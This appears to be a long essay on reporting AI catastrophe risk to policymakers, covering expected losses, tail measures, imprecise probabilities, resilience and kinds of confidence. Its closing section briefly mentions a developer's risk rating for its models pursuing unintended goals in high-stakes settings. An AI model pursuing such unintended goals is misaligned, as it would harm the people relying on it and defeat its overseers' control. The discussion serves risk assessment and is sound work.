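Most quantitative models of AI losses published in 2025 and 2026 report means. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

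Their main calculation holds the harm per successful attack fixed, so it cannot represent AI making the worst attacks more destructive. They compare the yearly total with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but note that the law's figure applies to a single incident. A thousand attacks costing $2 million each would add up to $2 billion in their model, though no single attack would come close to the legal threshold. They find the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a number.

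*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) simulates nine kinds of cyberattack and reports mean values, with ranges that cover the middle half of the simulated values. These ranges show uncertainty about the average yearly harm, but not how much worse than average a bad year could be.

Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. In the simulation based on their estimates, at least three-quarters of the values were below the mean. Language models playing the part of experts gave lower and narrower estimates for the same scenario. Murray and colleagues relied on language models alone for the other eight scenarios, so the published results may understate the tails. They acknowledge not modelling extreme losses separately, and suggest that decision makers may prefer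 to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends statements about whether expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. These help a regulator who limits average annual damage, but a regulator worried about one terrible year would need the probability that actual damage in a given year exceeds $1 billion.

Some papers do report a tail figure. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) measures the severity of mistakes by openly available language models and counts how many per million queries exceed each of six levels. At one high level, the counts range from about 3,000 for the best models to about 60,000 for the worst. These counts are points on an exceedance curve, taken directly from test results. The paper warns against extrapolating from its fitted curve, which readers would want to do to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

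A tail measure can leave out the most extreme losses. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) gives an example of a biased ranking algorithm with an expected annual loss of $55,884 and a "worst annual loss" of $81,589 at 95% confidence. The calculation uses only outcomes between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The 95th percentile within that band is the 86th percentile of all outcomes, so losses would exceed $81,589 in about one year in seven.

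The shortage of tail figures partly reflects a shortage of data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that insurers have mature methods for losses that strike many customers at once but no record of AI catastrophes to which they could fit them. They would have to borrow from cloud outages and similar events. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could cause losses across an insurer's whole portfolio. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and has a commercial interest in persuading insurers to prepare.)

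*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling the gap with invented disasters. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for such estimates for terrorism, such as the cost of a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the average catastrophe has a finite cost. Any cap on losses makes this true, but the assumption doesn't help an analyst choose the cap.

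*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has the most sensible reporting rule. It separates the expected loss from a "stressed" loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario and doesn't require a probability for that scenario. It allows expected shortfall only when the analyst can defend a distribution of losses. Nobody can do that for most AI catastrophes, so an adviser who follows the rule would describe the scenario and the resulting loss without giving a precise tail figure.

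### When a tiny probability drives the mean

Suppose someone claims that an AI system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of 10^15 units. The expected loss is 1,000 units, so a minister who follows the mean should accept a certain loss of 30 units to prevent it. Many people find this absurd. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough loss can outweigh any ordinary concern, however improbable the loss is.

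The first argument for following the mean anyway is that governments face many risks. A government that ignores 10,000 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, should expect about one disaster. This argument is weaker for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because good luck elsewhere can't make up for extinction.

Another argument proceeds by small steps. Most people would agree that a 90% chance of losing 10,000 units is worse than losing 1,000 for certain, and that an 81% chance of losing 100,000 is worse still. Each step makes the loss ten times larger and cuts its probability by a tenth. After 132 steps, the probability is below one in a million. Anyone who accepts every step must conclude that this tiny chance of a vast loss is worse than the certain loss. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to name a step at which the slightly smaller probability outweighs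 the tenfold larger loss.

The objection to fanaticism is partly about evidence. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in 100 trillion, yet the lower probability would reduce the expected loss from 1,000 units to 10 and make the safeguard a waste of money. The safeguard might itself have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster. A minister who followed the mean would be basing public spending on whichever estimate had the least evidence behind it.

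Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff can hide risks that add up. With a cutoff of one in a million, a government would ignore a thousand independent hazards that each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster, although together they have a 1 in 2,000 chance. Capping the loss assigned to any outcome avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the cap. For human extinction, it might be eight billion deaths, or far more if the loss of future generations counts. If an adviser sets the cap inside a model without telling the minister, the minister doesn't get to make that ethical choice.

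The objection also has less bearing on AI than critics sometimes suppose. It applies to arguments that accept a tiny probability and rely on the size of the loss to justify action. The expert panel's median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, which is high enough to act on without being fanatical.

An adviser can show how much the decision depends on the philosophy without settling it. In the table of AI losses, the 10,000-unit outcome supplies 72% of the combined mean. Counting it as a loss of only 1,000 lowers the mean from 70 units to 25, and the 30-unit safeguard is no longer worth buying. If the loss is counted in full and the chances of the smaller losses stay the same, the safeguard is worth buying whenever the chance of losing 10,000 exceeds about 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% estimate. The minister can then judge whether 0.1% is too small to act on, and whether the evidence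 is good enough to rule out that the chance has been overestimated fivefold.

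## Give a range: intervals and imprecise probabilities

An adviser who fears that an estimate could be five times too high may prefer to report a range. Suppose a briefing puts the risk of the 1,000-unit loss at "0.1% to 20%". The 3% break-even probability lies inside that range, so the minister can't tell whether to buy the 30-unit safeguard. The range is also ambiguous, because advisers use ranges like this to mean at least four different things.

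### Four meanings of "0.1% to 20%"

A range may be a credible interval, which contains an unknown quantity, such as a number of deaths, with a stated probability. An analyst might be 90% sure that an AI catastrophe would kill between 0.1% and 20% of the population. This interval describes how severe the catastrophe would be if it happened and doesn't measure how likely it is. If a summary leaves out the words "of the population", a minister may mistake the range for the probability of a catastrophe and compare it with a threshold set for that probability.

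The range may instead run from the lowest to the highest of several experts' answers. If nineteen experts answer 0.1% and one answers 20%, their mean is 1.1% and the safeguard is not worth buying. If nineteen answer 20% and one answers 0.1%, the range is the same but the mean is 19%. Asking more experts can widen this range but cannot narrow it, so a larger survey tends to make the risk look more uncertain. Reporting the middle half of the answers avoids that problem.

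The two ends of a range can also come from rival models. For example, one model of AI progress might imply a 0.1% risk and another 20%, with no model implying anything in between. A minister who has some idea which model is right can weight them accordingly, and should buy the safeguard if the pessimistic model gets more than about 15% of the weight.

The adviser may instead mean that the evidence doesn't rule out any probability between 0.1% and 20%, and gives no good reason to pick one or weight some more than others. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. It is the hardest kind of range to act on because the minister can't calculate a mean without weights.

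A few extra words, such as "the lowest and highest of 20 experts' answers", are enough to prevent the confusion.

### Lower and upper probabilities

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Seamus Bradley describes an imprecise probability as an imaginary committee whose members together represent one person's beliefs. Each member assigns a precise probability to every event. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member assigns it, here 0.1% for the loss, and its upper probability is the highest, here 20%. Each member's probabilities for the loss and for no loss add up to 100%, so the probability of no loss runs from 80% to 99.9%.

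The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, ties the two ends of the range to prices. Lecture notes from NC State University (2022) define the lower value of a gamble as the most you would pay for it, and the upper value as the least you would sell it for. Suppose a ticket pays 1,000 units if the loss happens. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 5% would buy the ticket for less than 50 units and sell it for more than 50. Someone whose probability runs from 0.1% to 20% would buy it below 1 unit and sell it above 200, but would do neither at prices in between. Buying the safeguard is in effect buying such a ticket for 30 units.

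The main argument for using a set of probabilities is that thin evidence doesn't justify anything more precise. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga opposes imprecise probabilities, but he quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls them "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

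A neutral number doesn't solve the problem, because what looks neutral depends on how someone describes the question. Suppose ice stays in a cloud for between one and four hours. If every duration is equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that it stays for more than two hours. But someone could just as well ask how fast the ice falls, which is inversely proportional to the duration. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that it stays for more than two hours is one third.

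Sometimes the evidence supports only a range. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, each with a 20% chance, and nobody knows how they are linked. The chance of both could be as low as zero, if one step prevents the other, or as high as 20%, if they always happen together. An adviser who assumed independence without evidence would report 4% and in effect recommend the safeguard.

Sets of probabilities can also explain a common preference that no single probability can. Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. If the chance of blue is instead given as a range from zero to two thirds, a cautious person can choose the known odds both times. The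 preference may not be rational, though. People may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

Walley (1999) warns in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that reporting only the two ends of a range can leave out information needed for a decision. In one example, someone judges that a football team is at most 50% likely to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements put the chance of a win between 33% and 50%, and the chance of a draw between 25% and 50%. A reader who sees only the two ranges might think a draw could be more likely than a win, which the judgements exclude.

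Ranges can hide the benefit of a safeguard in the same way. If a safeguard halves the risk, whatever the risk is, the range falls from 0.1–20% to 0.05–10%. A reader who sees only these overlapping ranges can't rule out that the safeguard raises the risk from 0.1% to 10%. The adviser should also report the range for the reduction, which is 0.05 to 10 percentage points.

### Rules for choosing with a set

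If the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, the expected loss without the safeguard is between 1 and 200 units. The minister needs a rule for comparing that range with the safeguard's fixed cost of 30 units.

Under the worst-case rule, each option is judged by its worst expected result under any probability in the set. Doing nothing could have an expected cost of 200 units, so the minister should buy the safeguard at any price below 200. The lower end of the range makes no difference, so the answer would be the same if the range were 19% to 20%. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, call the rule "arguably too cautious" for this reason. The rule does not always favour precaution, however. If the safeguard itself had a 0% to 25% chance of causing a 1,000-unit loss, its worst expected cost would be 280 units and the minister should reject it.

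The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Doing nothing is best at 0.1% and buying is best at 20%, so this rule permits either. Levi adds further conditions that depend on the decision maker's values, and these may rule out one of the two options.

A third approach takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. If the worst gets weight a, the weighted loss from doing nothing is a × 200 + (1 − a) × 1, which exceeds 30 when a is above about 15%. A minister who weights the two results equally should pay up to 100.5 units, while one who gives the worst 10% should decline to pay 30. The calculation is the same as weighting two rival models, but here the weight expresses how cautious the minister wants to be, so evidence cannot show that it is wrong.

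Some philosophers think these rules are a mistake. Richard Bradley and colleagues quote John Broome, who advises decision makers without firm probabilities to stick with expected values and "do your best with probabilities and values".

### Elga's argument for a single number

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on a range. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers this person two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

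Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of the bets, because A is attractive when the chance of rain is below 60% and B when it is above 40%. But under a permissive rule, someone with the range may refuse A and then B, and miss out on a guaranteed $5.

Governments can make this mistake too. Suppose an AI system would earn 50 units but might cause the 1,000-unit loss, with a probability between 0.1% and 20%. One department refuses to approve the system because the risk might be 20%, and another refuses to pay for the safeguard because the risk might be only 0.1%. Each refusal is defensible on its own, but approving the system with the safeguard would have guaranteed a gain of 20 units.

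One response is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is then worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of 45%, it is also too vague to justify a price of $45.

Another response is to require anyone who refuses A to accept B. Elga replies that refusing A doesn't change what B pays or how likely rain is. Someone who refused A and cares only about money therefore faces the same choice about B as someone who never heard of A, and rationality can't require only one of them to accept it.

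Elga (2012) has since withdrawn part of the argument, accepting in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the worst-case rule avoids the problem if people plan ahead. They can see that after taking A they would also take B, because that guarantees the $5, but after refusing A they would refuse B and gain nothing. They therefore take both.

Other philosophers defend more permissive rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), thinks that such sequences support imprecise probabilities once we appreciate how complex our intuitions about rational choice are. Seamus Bradley adds that a lack of good decision rules would not show that imprecise probabilities describe belief badly. When someone has no basis for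 saying which of two options is better, choosing will be difficult under any theory.

For a minister, the practical lesson is to consider linked decisions together. Elga's argument gives much less reason to invent a precise probability.

### When learning widens the range

More evidence can make an imprecise probability less precise, which philosophers call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, a friend has a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. The friend writes the claim on one side of the coin and its opposite on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

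The coin has landed heads only if the claim is true. Your probability of heads was exactly 50% before you looked. It now equals your probability that the claim is true, which ranges from 0% to 100%. The range would have widened just as much if the opposite claim had landed face up.

Tests of AI systems could have this effect. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 5% chance of causing the 1,000-unit loss, and that a harmless system gets a clean test result half the time. Nobody knows whether a dangerous system is easier to catch or better at looking safe, so its chance of a clean result could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Whether the result is clean or bad, the risk then ranges from about 2.1% to 7.8%. Before the test, the minister had a clear reason to buy the 30-unit safeguard, because the 5% risk was above the 3% break-even point. After the test, the range includes values both below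 and above 3%.

White finds it strange that you can hold a precise probability while knowing that it will widen into a range whatever you learn. Seamus Bradley replies that the same thing could happen to a group of reasonable people. They might all start at 5% but disagree about whether a clean result would be reassuring or alarming. They disagreed about the test all along, but this didn't affect their estimates of the risk until the result arrived.

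This explains well why the range widens, but the difficulty for decisions remains. Suppose the safeguard costs 60 units. At a risk of 5% the expected loss is 50, so the minister declines. After either test result the risk could be as high as 7.8%, so a minister who follows the worst-case rule buys the safeguard. Running the test therefore guarantees that the minister spends 60 units to avoid an expected loss of 50, and the minister would pay up to 10 units to prevent it. Elga's correction mentions this general defect of the worst-case rule. A sensible minister would first pay for research into what the test result means.

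A range can also be so wide that evidence can't change it. Suppose a study's findings are ten times as likely if the loss isn't coming as if it is. Dividing the odds by ten changes a range of 0.1–20% to about 0.01–2.4%. But an adviser who reported 0–100% to be modest would have to keep that range after the study, because evidence can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

### The climate panel's two scales

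The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reports probability and the quality of the evidence separately. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a 66–100% chance, "very unlikely" means 0–10% and "extremely unlikely" means 0–5%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

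In its 2013 report, the IPCC used both scales to describe how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. It had high confidence that the warming was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6°C.

Separate scales would be useful for AI risk, but these words are too coarse for the safeguard decision. Both "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" include probabilities above and below 3%, so a minister would need the numbers.

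Richard Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC gave probabilities for the same outcome at two levels of confidence. In their invented example, scientists have medium confidence that the chance of more than 6°C is below 10%, but high confidence only that it is below 20%. Scientists who report only one of these statements choose between precision and confidence for their readers, and someone planning sea defences might choose differently from someone planning next year's crops.

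### Wider ranges for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed in 2013 that people should require more confidence in a probability when more is at stake. Riding a bus without a ticket and building a nuclear plant near a town both combine a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome with a large chance of a good one. The usual rules treat the two decisions alike if the plant's gains and losses are the bus rider's multiplied by the same large number. Hill thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious about the plant.

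Under Hill's approach, experts supply several ranges, each inside the next. The narrowest contains their best estimates, and they are more confident in each wider range. The decision maker chooses how much confidence the stakes require, then applies a decision rule, such as the worst-case rule, to the matching range. The table shows three such ranges for the 1,000-unit loss.

| Confidence | Range | Worst expected loss | Average of best and worst |
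|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% to 2.5% | 25 | 17.5 |
| Medium | 0.5% to 5% | 50 | 27.5 |
| High | 0.1% to 20% | 200 | 100.5 |

Suppose a small company can pay 0.3 units for a safeguard that prevents a loss of 10, a minister can pay 30 to prevent a loss of 1,000, and an alliance of countries can pay 30,000 to prevent a loss of a million. All three safeguards break even if the probability of the loss is 3%, so given a single probability, all three buyers should make the same choice. If the company accepts low confidence and uses the worst-case rule, it should decline, because the highest probability in its range is 2.5%. A minister who requires medium confidence should buy, and so should an alliance that requires high confidence. If every safeguard cost twice as much, the break-even probability would be 6% and only the alliance should buy.

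The choice of rule still matters. A minister who averages the best and worst results would decline the 30-unit safeguard at medium confidence and buy it at high confidence.

The approach has the advantage of letting experts judge which probabilities the evidence supports while the minister decides how cautious to be. Experts need only put the ranges in order of confidence, without saying that one deserves, for example, twice as much confidence as another. Someone who can't settle on a single probability would probably find such exact weights just as hard to defend.

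Two groups of experts may mean different things by "high confidence", and Richard Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common scale for it. In *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018) set out how the IPCC could relate its two scales more consistently. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel couldn't apply their model coherently and that adopting it might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) continued the dispute in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, a reply to a published critique.

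Hill's approach is harder to defend for human extinction than for losses that a government can compare with other large risks. Few stakes could be higher, so the minister would presumably need the widest range. If experts were very confident only that the risk was below 60%, the worst-case rule would justify spending up to 600 units to prevent the 1,000-unit loss, even if their best estimate was 1%.

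### Report the best estimate with the range

A range of 0.1% to 20% is enough for the minister to decide on the safeguard only if it costs less than 1 unit or more than 200. If the cost falls between those amounts, the minister needs more information than the two ends of the range.

The same range could contain a best estimate of 0.3% or 15%, and readers who aren't told which may assume something near the middle. Seamus Bradley describes a version of imprecise probability theory by Aidan Lyon that addresses this problem by adding a "best guess" to the set of probabilities. A best estimate is also easier to score than a range. Bradley cites a proof that no numerical scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can reward honest reporting in the way that squared error does for single forecasts.

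But the best estimate can't replace the range. If an adviser reports only 2%, the minister will decline the safeguard without learning that the evidence doesn't exclude 20%. An adviser could instead write, "Our best estimate is 2%. We have high confidence only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%." The minister can then take a weighted average of the expected losses at 2% and 20%, which are 20 and 200 units. A weight of just 6% on the worst case is enough to justify buying the safeguard. The minister can't tell from the 2% or the 20% how far new evidence would be likely to move the best estimate.

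## Say how far the estimate could move

An adviser can say how far an estimate could move in a single clause, such as "5%, though a six-month study would move it to either 1% or 21%". Philosophers first described this property in terms of the evidence the estimate already rests on, and later in terms of how much new evidence would be likely to change it.

### From weight of evidence to resilience

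In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. He compared an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions are unknown. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but there is more evidence for that answer with the first urn. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight. He found it much harder to say how weight should affect a decision, or when there is enough of it to act.

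The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a more measurable idea in a 1977 paper on "resiliency". It starts with a list of facts that someone might learn, leaving out the answer itself. The resilience of a probability is one minus the furthest that any fact on the list would move it. If the most disruptive fact would move a 5% estimate to 25%, the estimate's resilience is 0.8.

Resilience therefore depends on which evidence is on the list. A coin's 50% chance of heads is resilient to the results of earlier tosses, but not to exact measurements of how hard someone flicked it. Resilience can also change while the weight of evidence stays the same. If a minister hears that a laboratory will publish a decisive test next week, the 5% estimate becomes much less resilient, even though it has no more evidence behind it than before.

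In 2020, Lewis advised stating an estimate's resilience alongside the precise number. Forecasters can do this in several ways, such as by giving a standard error or a credible interval ("5%, with a standard error of four points"). Lewis thinks this works best when people can eventually learn the true value, such as the area of the Mediterranean. Nobody will ever observe the true probability of an AI catastrophe, only whether one happened, so it is unclear what the four points measure.

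Advisers can also say how far they expect the estimate to move after a stated amount of work, for example "5%, but another month would probably move it by two points". This suits a minister who is deciding whether to wait a month, and anyone can check it afterwards. But a month of thinking and a month of testing a new model may move the estimate by very different amounts, so the adviser needs to specify the work.

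The remaining form is an interval for what a better forecaster would say. Lewis's example is a 12% forecast with a 95% chance that the median superforecaster's answer would be between 0% and 45%. Such an interval is informative when superforecasters are better judges of the question. It is less useful for extinction from AI, because superforecasters and experts have so far been equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's questions.

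All of these differ from an imprecise probability, because the forecaster still has a single number to act on.

### Does precision mislead?

Some forecasters round their numbers to avoid looking too sure of them. Lewis cites two studies in which sorting forecasts into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters significantly less accurate. Superforecasters also lost accuracy when the researchers rounded their answers to the nearest ten percentage points, but not to the nearest five. Ordinary forecasters did not become significantly less accurate at ten points, which Lewis attributes to the difficulty of detecting a small loss.

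These results give little reassurance to anyone who forecasts catastrophes. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points turns 2% into 0% and 3% into 5%, so rounding alone could determine whether the minister buys the 30-unit safeguard.

Precise figures can still mislead listeners. People who hear "a 12.4% chance of famine" will reasonably assume the speaker knows the subject, because few people give decimals for a guess. Someone who has read nothing about Sudan could sound better informed than a specialist who says "about 10%". A statement of resilience should correct that impression, but a newspaper may print the 12.4% and leave out the statement.

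Rounding an estimate is a poor substitute for saying how far it could move, because listeners will fix on the rounded number too, and "roughly 10%" leaves them guessing whether 30% is possible. It seems better to keep as many digits as the decision can use. If the threshold is 3%, a minister needs to tell 2% from 4%, but hardly needs to tell 3.1% from 3.2%. Advisers can describe the expected movement even less precisely, since "a few points either way" is usually enough to show that the estimate is a guess.

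### Two beliefs with the same mean

A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes uncertainty about how often an event happens. A forecaster who uses it reasons as if they had already seen a + b cases, with the event happening in a of them, so their estimate is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 19) and Beta(50, 950) both give 5%, but the first is based on 20 imaginary cases and the second on 1,000. If the event then happens in s of n real trials, the estimate becomes (a + s)/(a + b + n).

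| | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(50, 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 5% | 5% |
| 90% credible interval for the true frequency | 0.3% to 14.6% | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| Estimate after one trial with an event | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| Estimate after one trial without an event | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Standard deviation of the movement after 20 trials | 3.4 points | 0.1 points |

The credible interval is easy to confuse with the expected movement in the last row. The interval covers where the estimate could end up after an unlimited number of trials. The expected movement is how far the estimate would typically move after 20, which is what a minister who can get only 20 trials needs to know.

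Trials of this kind are possible for safety devices, and perhaps for small AI accidents, but not for extinction, where the distribution can only show how strongly a forecaster would resist changing their estimate.

### Why the movements must balance

A Beta(1, 19) distribution gives an estimate of 5%. An event in the next trial would raise the estimate by about 4.5 points, to 9.52%, while a trial without one would lower it by only 0.24 points, to 4.76%. But the fall is nineteen times as likely as the rise, so the average estimate after the trial is still 5% (5% × 9.52% + 95% × 4.76%).

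The same balance holds for any evidence. If X is the catastrophe and E is a possible finding, then:

P(X) = P(E) × P(X | E) + P(not E) × P(X | not E)

The left-hand side is the probability the forecaster holds now, and the right-hand side is the average of the probabilities they might hold after looking. A forecaster who says "5%, but I expect it to be higher on average once next year's models come out" has made a mistake, because today's estimate should already include the bad news they expect.

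An estimate of "5%, but it will probably fall" can be consistent. Forecasts with a deadline usually behave this way. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 should shrink a little with each safe year, and these likely small declines balance the small chance that the estimate jumps to 100% because the catastrophe happens.

One of Lewis's sample phrases, that an estimate might go "up or down by a factor of 2", needs care. Applied to a 5% estimate, it suggests that 10% and 2.5% are equally likely results. Their average is 6.25%, so a forecaster who believed that should already have reported 6.25%. For 5% to be right, the fall to 2.5% must be twice as likely as the rise to 10%.

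### When resilience changes the decision

If the minister's 5% estimate is so firm that no study could shift it, a study would be worth nothing and the minister should buy the safeguard.

Now suppose a study would reveal that the risk is really 1%, with a chance of 80%, or 21%, with a chance of 20%. The estimate today is still 5%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and a minister who had to decide today should still buy. But a minister who can wait will decline the safeguard if the answer is 1%, accepting an expected loss of 10 units, and will buy it for 30 if the answer is 21%. The expected cost is then:

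0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 units

Waiting saves 16 of the 30 units, which is the most the minister should pay for the study.

This assumes that nothing can go wrong before the results arrive. Suppose instead that a share f of the danger falls in that period. If the risk is 1%, delay makes no difference, because the minister would never have bought the safeguard. If the risk is 21%, the minister is unprotected while waiting, which adds an expected loss of 210 × f. That case has a 20% chance, so delay adds about 42 × f overall. Waiting is worthwhile until f exceeds about 38%, so the study is valuable enough to justify some exposure to the danger.

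A study's value depends on whether it could change the decision, not just on how far it could move the estimate. A study that would move the estimate from 5% to 4% or 9% is worth nothing, because the minister would buy the safeguard in either case. A study that would move it from 3% to 2% or 4%, with equal chances, is worth 5 units. An adviser with room for only one fact about resilience should therefore give the chance that the estimate will cross the threshold.

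The same comparison works for the two beta distributions. With Beta(1, 19), there is a 49% chance that 20 trials produce no event, which would lower the estimate to 2.5%. Declining the safeguard would then save 5 units on average, so the trials are worth about 2.4 units. With Beta(50, 950), it would take 667 trials without an event to bring the estimate below 3%.

This answers Keynes's question of when to stop gathering evidence, which is when more evidence would cost more than the expected improvement in the decision is worth. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes the expected result worse for someone who acts on a single probability, because that person can always stick with the original choice. The guarantee doesn't extend to a minister who applies the worst-case rule to a range of probabilities and may therefore pay to avoid a test.

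### Three kinds of confidence

American intelligence agencies report their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability, but "confidence" can be as vague as "likely". In 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. That might have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that it was only 60% likely but most analysts agreed on it.

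In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the estimate's responsiveness to new information.

An estimate is reliable to the extent that it rests on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that they almost certainly don't have a rare disease. The doctor might be relying only on how few people have the disease, or on a series of tests that found no sign of it. The probability may be the same either way, but only the tests provide evidence about this patient.

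Good evidence can still leave a wide range of reasonable opinion. For example, climate scientists run detailed simulations, but different models and data lead them to substantially different conclusions. People with little evidence can also agree closely because they share a strong assumption.

Responsiveness is close to what Lewis calls resilience, though Friedman and Zeckhauser stress that responsiveness depends on the time and money available. Their example is the chance that the United States and China will go to war by 2030. Any estimate is speculative and open to dispute, but more study is unlikely to change it in time to be useful, so a government gains little by waiting. The long-term risk of extinction from AI may be similar, given that four months of argument barely changed the views of participants in the 2022 tournament. Delay makes sense only if better evidence is coming, but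 officials often treat thin evidence as reason enough to wait.

How far an estimate could move can affect when a decision is made, as it did in the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to find out more. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. By spring 2011, officials had run out of practical ways to improve those estimates, and the people in the compound might have left at any time. Obama ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the estimates' responsiveness to new information was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed since the autumn.

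They contrast this with President Bush's decision in 2007 not to bomb a nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were nearly certain that the reactor was for military use, but it was years away from producing material for a weapon, so they had time to keep watching it. This case is less clear because, according to the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, Bush also thought that low confidence in the existence of a wider weapons programme made an attack hard to justify. Unreliable evidence might have been enough to stop the attack even if the analysts had had nothing more to learn.

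Reliability matters especially when a policy imposes harm. A court requires evidence, not just strong suspicion, before it jails someone. Similarly, a government needs more reliable evidence to ban an AI system than to pay for a safeguard.

### Do decision makers notice the difference?

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security officials at the US National War College in 2016. Each official read three scenarios. One proposed a raid to rescue hostages who had either a 60% or a 75% chance of being in a certain building. The scenarios also varied at random in how reliable the evidence was, how much the analysts disagreed and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with four statements about the decision.

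Probability and all three kinds of confidence affected the officials' answers. Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether they wanted to gather more information before choosing, as it should. The table shows their average support for delaying the choice.

| | Further study could change the assessment | Further study would change it little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
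| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the analysts mostly agreed, learning that further study would change little lowered support for delay by 0.88 points. When they disagreed, it lowered support by only 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disagreement is a weak reason to ask for more study if that study won't change the assessment, though Friedman and Zeckhauser regard the officials' response as a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Perhaps the officials didn't believe the analysts, or hoped that delay would at least produce a consensus. An adviser on AI risk should expect a minister who hears that experts disagree to want another study, and should explain what it could realistically find.

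In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the pattern of their ratings varied systematically from question to question. People without training can evidently tell the three ideas apart. The experiment didn't test whether the forecasts people described as likely to change were the ones that later changed.

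### A low risk that depends on limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals in high-stakes settings as "low". In its previous report, in February, it had rated the risk "very low". A reader who sees only these labels can't tell how far the estimate moved, or whether it came closer to a threshold such as 3%.

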